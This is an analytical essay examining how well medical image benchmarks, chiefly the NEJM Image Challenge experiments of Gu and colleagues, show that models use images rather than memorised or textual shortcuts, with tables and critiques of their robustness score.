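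The old cues probably explain little of this. BERT could learn them from 1,210 training items, whereas these models saw at most four examples. The word "not" also hardly helps on the test items. Memorization is a more serious possibility, because the dataset has been public for years. *ArgBench* also lists the input as a claim and two warrants and does not mention the reason. If the prompts left the reason out, the models were matching warrants to claims, not following whole arguments.

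A mirrored set would help rule out memorised answers, but *ArgBench* uses only the original items, and published scores for recent models on the mirrored items are hard to find. *ACCORD* (2024) applies a similar idea to commonsense questions. It adds a context that makes a different option correct, so a model that repeats the usual answer will be wrong.

Anyone who runs the mirrored set on these models will need to count unusable replies separately. When Ajjour and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama's ARCT score fell from 0.908 to 0.549, and it sometimes ignored the required answer format. Qwen failed to finish its reasoning on 78% of the items in *ArgBench*'s argument-reasoning tasks, and Ajjour and colleagues gave those items random labels. Random labels pull the score on a mirrored set towards 50%, the same score a model would get by ignoring the claim.

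## Distractor and image swaps on medical image questions

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues replaced the images in medical questions so that a different option became correct. They also replaced the distractors in questions from the same source.

The questions came from the Image Challenge, a public weekly quiz run by the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each has an image and five options, and many have a short case history that reveals the answer. In *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5% with the image and 90% without it on 200 items with such histories.

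Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 items that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. A typical item has the question "What is the diagnosis?" and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, a model should score about 20% by guessing, but GPT-5 scored 37.7%.

### Replacing the distractors

The team replaced one, two, three or all four distractors with options from other items in the quiz, and ran each version with and without the image.

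| Model and input | Original | One replaced | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | 37.1% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 17.1% |
| o3, no image | 37.7% | 29.7% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini, no image | 33.7% | 36.6% | 32.6% | 24.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5, with image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
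| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image | 67.4% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 82.3% | 92.6% |
| o3, with image | 61.7% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 80.6% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini, with image | 58.9% | 62.4% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, with image | 46.3% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 65.1% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o scored below 4% in every version without the image, because it usually refused to answer.

With all four distractors replaced, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image, which is chance level for five options, and 90.9% with it. The 71-point difference must come from the image. This is good evidence that GPT-5 uses images, but it covers only an easy task. A model can use a photograph of a rash to rule out a disease of the colon, much as it could use the question to rule out answers about the wrong organ in the surgical videos.

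Some of GPT-5's fall without the image may be due to shuffling the options rather than to the new distractors. In the published examples the original options are in alphabetical order, and the team shuffled them when making the replacements. In a separate test they only shuffled the original options, and GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. Measured from 32.0%, the new distractors lowered its score by 12 points instead of 18. Shuffling made no difference to o4-mini's score. The margin of error on each score is about 7 points, so GPT-5's drop from shuffling may be chance.

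### What the fall to chance suggests

If the keys had a recognisable style, GPT-5 should have kept some of its advantage after the swap. Suppose it spotted the key by its wording on 22% of the items and guessed on the rest, which gives its original score of 37.7%. If the replacements came evenly from all the options of other items, four in five were distractors in those items and would lack that style. GPT-5 should then have scored about 30% with four replacements, or 27% if its true starting score was the 32% it got with shuffled options. It scored 20%, and the other models that answered did no better.

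The usable information therefore seems to have been in the original set of options, not in the key's text alone. This conclusion depends on how the team chose the replacements, which the paper does not fully explain. If the replacements were all keys from other items, a model that recognises keys by their style would also fall to 20%.

Gu and colleagues think the models had memorised patterns linking questions to options. This is plausible because the quiz and its answers are public. When the stem is only "What is the diagnosis?" and the image is missing, only the list of options identifies the item. A model that had memorised the quiz could recognise the list and recall the answer, but not after the list had changed.

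The models may instead have used a pattern in how people write distractors. A quiz editor starts from the correct diagnosis and looks for diseases that could be confused with it. This could make the key the most typical option, as seems to have happened when Ovcharov chose donors for their similarity to the key. A model could then pick the key without having seen the item before. Using four unrelated distractors would also remove this pattern, so the fall to chance fits both explanations.

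There is some evidence that such patterns exist. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer medical questions using only the options, their lengths and the name of the benchmark. It scored 34.5% on NEJM items that were not in its training set, compared with 20% by chance. However, the web text used to pretrain the model may have included the NEJM quiz.

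In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it outperformed leading models that were given the images, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen 2.5 was released a year before the benchmark, so memory of the test items is unlikely to explain the result. But the model was trained on many questions from the same benchmark, so its success does not show how GPT-5 answered the NEJM items.

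The scores with three distractors replaced are harder to explain by resemblance between the options. The key and the one remaining original distractor should stand out as a related pair among three unrelated diseases. A model that noticed this and guessed between the two would score 50%. The four models scored between 21% and 27%, so they do not seem to have used resemblance in this simple way.

### How to separate the two explanations

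New quiz items would be the best test, because a model cannot have memorised an item published after its training. If models still score above chance (20%) on new items without the images, the way people write the options is probably responsible. A score at chance would suggest that the models had memorised the older items.

A tester could also keep the old keys and ask clinicians to write new distractors for them. Remembering the old option lists would no longer help a model, but the new lists would again contain any pattern that comes from writing distractors to fit a key.

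Asking a model to reconstruct part of an item is a more direct check for memory. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models only the options from text-only medical exams and asked them to supply the question. The strongest models produced a matching question for one item in four. They were about as accurate on the items they could not reconstruct as on those they could, so their scores evidently did not depend on the questions they could reproduce. A match does not prove memory, as was also true in the earlier tests where models guessed the question.

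This check would not work on the 175 NEJM items, because "What is the diagnosis?" is easy to guess. Hiding one distractor and asking the model to supply it, as Ovcharov did with the judges' exam, would be more informative.

### "Unknown" as an option

In another version, the team replaced one distractor with the word "Unknown". Without the image, GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, Gemini's from 37.1% to 45.7% and o4-mini's from 33.7% to 42.3%. But o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%, although the paper describes an improvement across all models. With the image, all five models improved by 2 to 7 points.

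Gu and colleagues conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak distractor rather than as a way to abstain. The size of GPT-5's gain fits this. If GPT-5 could find the key on 22% of the items and guessed on the rest, ignoring "Unknown" would leave it four options to guess from instead of five and raise its score to 41.6%, close to the actual 42.9%.

This is less clearly a fault. The prompt limited answers to the letter and text of an option and included no warning that the image might be missing. The results table also keeps the original diagnosis as the key, so "Unknown" counted as wrong, although the worked examples in the appendix mark it as correct when the image is missing.

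### Replacing the image

For the image swap, the team picked 40 NEJM items whose answers depend closely on visible features. They searched Google Images for the same type of image, of the same body part, showing a disease named in one of the distractors, and checked by hand that each image matched its label. With the new image, that distractor became the correct answer, while the wording of the item stayed the same.

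As with the earlier context swaps, the table gives the highest score a model could get by repeating its old answers and the smallest possible share of questions it answered correctly both before and after the swap.

| Model | Original image | New image | Limit for repeated answers | Right both times, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 19.2% | 28.3% |
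| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 63.3% | 0% |

Gu and colleagues say that the models failed to revise their answers and relied on learned links between images and labels. The first claim is too strong. GPT-5 scored three times the highest score it could have got by repeating its earlier answers, and it switched from the old correct answer to the new one in at least 35% of cases. Only the image had changed, so GPT-5 must have been using the image.

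The second claim does not explain the result well. A model that has learned to link a certain rash with lichen planus should do well when the new image shows that rash. A model that had only linked one particular NEJM photograph with its answer would fail after the swap, but so would a model that is weak at reading unfamiliar images.

GPT-5's drop of nearly 32 points is still larger than the margin of error, which would be about 19 points even with only 40 independent items. But the sample is too small to rank GPT-5, Gemini and o3 on the new images, or to tell whether GPT-4o improved.

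The effective sample may be larger than 40, but not by much. A score of 83.3% is impossible with 40 answers but fits 100 correct out of 120. The worked examples have three replacement images per item, so the team probably counted each item three times. But answers to the same item are not independent, because they share a stem and options.

### Old answers or misread images

The paper does not report how often the models kept their old answers. That count matters because a model that still answers "dermatomyositis" may not be using the new image, whereas one that switches to a third disease has probably used the image but misidentified the disease.

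The appendix gives the individual answers for three items. With three new images per item and five models, there are 45 answers:

| Answer after the swap | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| New key | 18 |
| Original key | 12 |
| Another option | 15 |

In more than half of the errors in these examples, the model did not choose the original key. GPT-5 gave the new key five times out of nine, the original key twice and another option twice. Three items chosen as illustrations cannot represent all 40, but the team could do a full count from the answers it already has.

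In one of the three items, the original image showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the team replaced it with an image labelled as a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disorder, instead of repeating the original answer. This shared mistake suggests that the replacement image was misleading or hard to read.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder. They checked that each image matched its label, but did not report how well clinicians did on the new items. If clinicians also lost 30 points, the models' loss would be little evidence of shortcuts. GPT-4o's stable score is weak evidence against a large rise in difficulty, since harder images should have lowered its score too.

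### A control for the image swap

To help separate these causes, the tester could also replace the image with another picture of the *same* disease, so that the old answer stays correct. If GPT-5 lost 30 points with this swap too, unfamiliar or unclear images would explain the loss.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, included this control. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In one version the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its initially right answers when the correct answer stayed the same and 54% when it was reversed. The difference shows that it was using the X-rays, but it still kept 46% of the answers that the swap had made wrong.

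Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the answer and 13.6% in the control, where the answer stayed the same. Most of its changes on the reversed questions therefore had nothing to do with the finding in question. Without the control, the 15% might have been mistaken for slight use of the image.

The amount of text in a question also affects how much a model responds to an image swap. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange et al., 2026) replaced chest X-rays in questions to MedGemma-27B, with and without the original radiology report in the prompt. The model changed 20.9% of its answers without the report and 4.3% with it. These are not error rates, because the correct answer often stayed the same after the swap. But they suggest that models would respond less to a new image in NEJM items with detailed case histories than in items with almost no text.

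### The robustness score

Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a robustness score from 0 to 1. For each of five tests they calculate a fragility value f, and the overall score is

R = 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅) / 5

The first value is the drop in accuracy when the team removes the images from the full NEJM set and a similar set from JAMA, another medical journal. The second is how far accuracy exceeds 20% on the 175 items without their images. A model therefore loses points if removing the images lowers its accuracy in the first test, and also if it scores above 20% without them in the second. This could be fair if the first test used only items answerable from text, but the full sets also contain items that require the image.

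The third value is the drop when the options are in a new order, and the fifth is the drop after the image swap. The fourth covers the distractor replacements:

f₄ = 0.5 × drop without the image + 0.3 × gain with the image + 0.2 × gain from "Unknown" without the image

Drops and gains are fractions of 1, and a change in the opposite direction counts as zero. The middle term counts improvement with easier distractors as fragility. GPT-4o's score with the image rose from 46.3% to 84.0%, which adds 0.11 to its fragility on this test. Any model that can use an image to rule out absurd options will also improve, unless its original score is near 100%.

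Applying the formula to the published results gives the following scores. The last two rows are imaginary models.

| Model | Accuracy on the 175 items with the image | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 0.82 |
| o3 | 61.7% | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 0.95 |
| Guesses at random on every item | 20% | 1.00 |
| Perfect with the image, guesses without it | 100% | 0.85 |

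A random guesser gets a perfect score because none of the tests can change its expected accuracy. A model that reads every image correctly loses 0.15 because it fails when there is no image. The paper uses this score to argue that newer models may be more brittle than older ones, but the formula favours models whose accuracy has little room to fall.

### Refusals counted as errors

GPT-4o's high robustness score also depends on its refusals. Without the image, it answered only 6 of the 175 items (3.4%) correctly. If it was right 20% of the time when it chose an option, it would have declined about 83% of the items. The paper does not report the refusal rate.

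Gu and colleagues recognise that refusing may be the better response when a necessary image is missing, yet they count a refusal as an error. This can lower or raise a model's robustness score. On the full NEJM set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 37.3% without the images, and any refusals there make it look more fragile. On the 175 items, refusing keeps its accuracy below chance, so it isn't penalised for above-chance guessing. Its accuracy also has almost no room to fall when the team shuffles the options or replaces distractors.

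Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would avoid this. The prompt wording also needs to be the same across models, because it affects how they respond to a missing image. Gu and colleagues' prompt refers to "the provided image" even when there is none. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess, so scores from the two kinds of prompt are not comparable.

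### Separating the question, the options and the image

Removing the image leaves both the question and the options, so it cannot show which of them helped. In MedQA-MM, Wang and colleagues separated the two by testing newer models with four combinations of input on 7,706 items from six medical image benchmarks, including NEJM and JAMA. They then built a harder set of 1,000 items, also called MedQA-MM, from three of the benchmarks.

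| Input | GPT-5.4, all six benchmarks | Average of 13 open-model setups, all six benchmarks | The 1,000 harder items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 32.1% | 29.7% | 12.3% |
| Image and options | 52.3% | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Question and options | 61.6% | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Everything | 73.3% | 62.6% | 26.6% |

Chance is about 22% on the six benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored about 10 points above chance with the options alone, and another 29.5 points higher when it also had the question. Most of its above-chance accuracy without images therefore came from the question text, which often includes a case history. Adding the image raised accuracy by 20 points when the model had only the options, but by only 12 when it also had the question, so some of the information in the image was also in the text.

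Wang and colleagues also tested a milder distractor swap. In 306 items where the key was the longest option, they lengthened one or two distractors, for instance by spelling out an abbreviation, and kept the key and the image. Average accuracy across 17 model setups fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the lengthened distractors 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. General confusion would not explain this shift towards longer options. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, lost only 1.8 points, within its margin of error, so it relied little on length when given the complete item.

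The 5.2% score on the 1,000 harder items without the image is far below the 20% or more that guessing would score, which suggests that the question and options are misleading rather than just useless without the image. The team chose items partly for their dependence on the image, and this kind of selection tends to keep items whose text points to a wrong answer. The rise from 5.2% to 26.6% therefore probably overstates how much the image would help on ordinary items.

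Asadi and colleagues' filter shows how strong this effect can be. They removed every item that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, including lucky guesses. This removed 77% of the items in MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, also below chance.

Selecting difficult items can also raise the share of faulty ones. Medical experts classified 70 errors on MedQA-MM and attributed 29 to problems with the item or its data, 15 to misread images and 21 to faulty reasoning. A low score on these items may therefore result from errors in the answer key as well as errors by the model.
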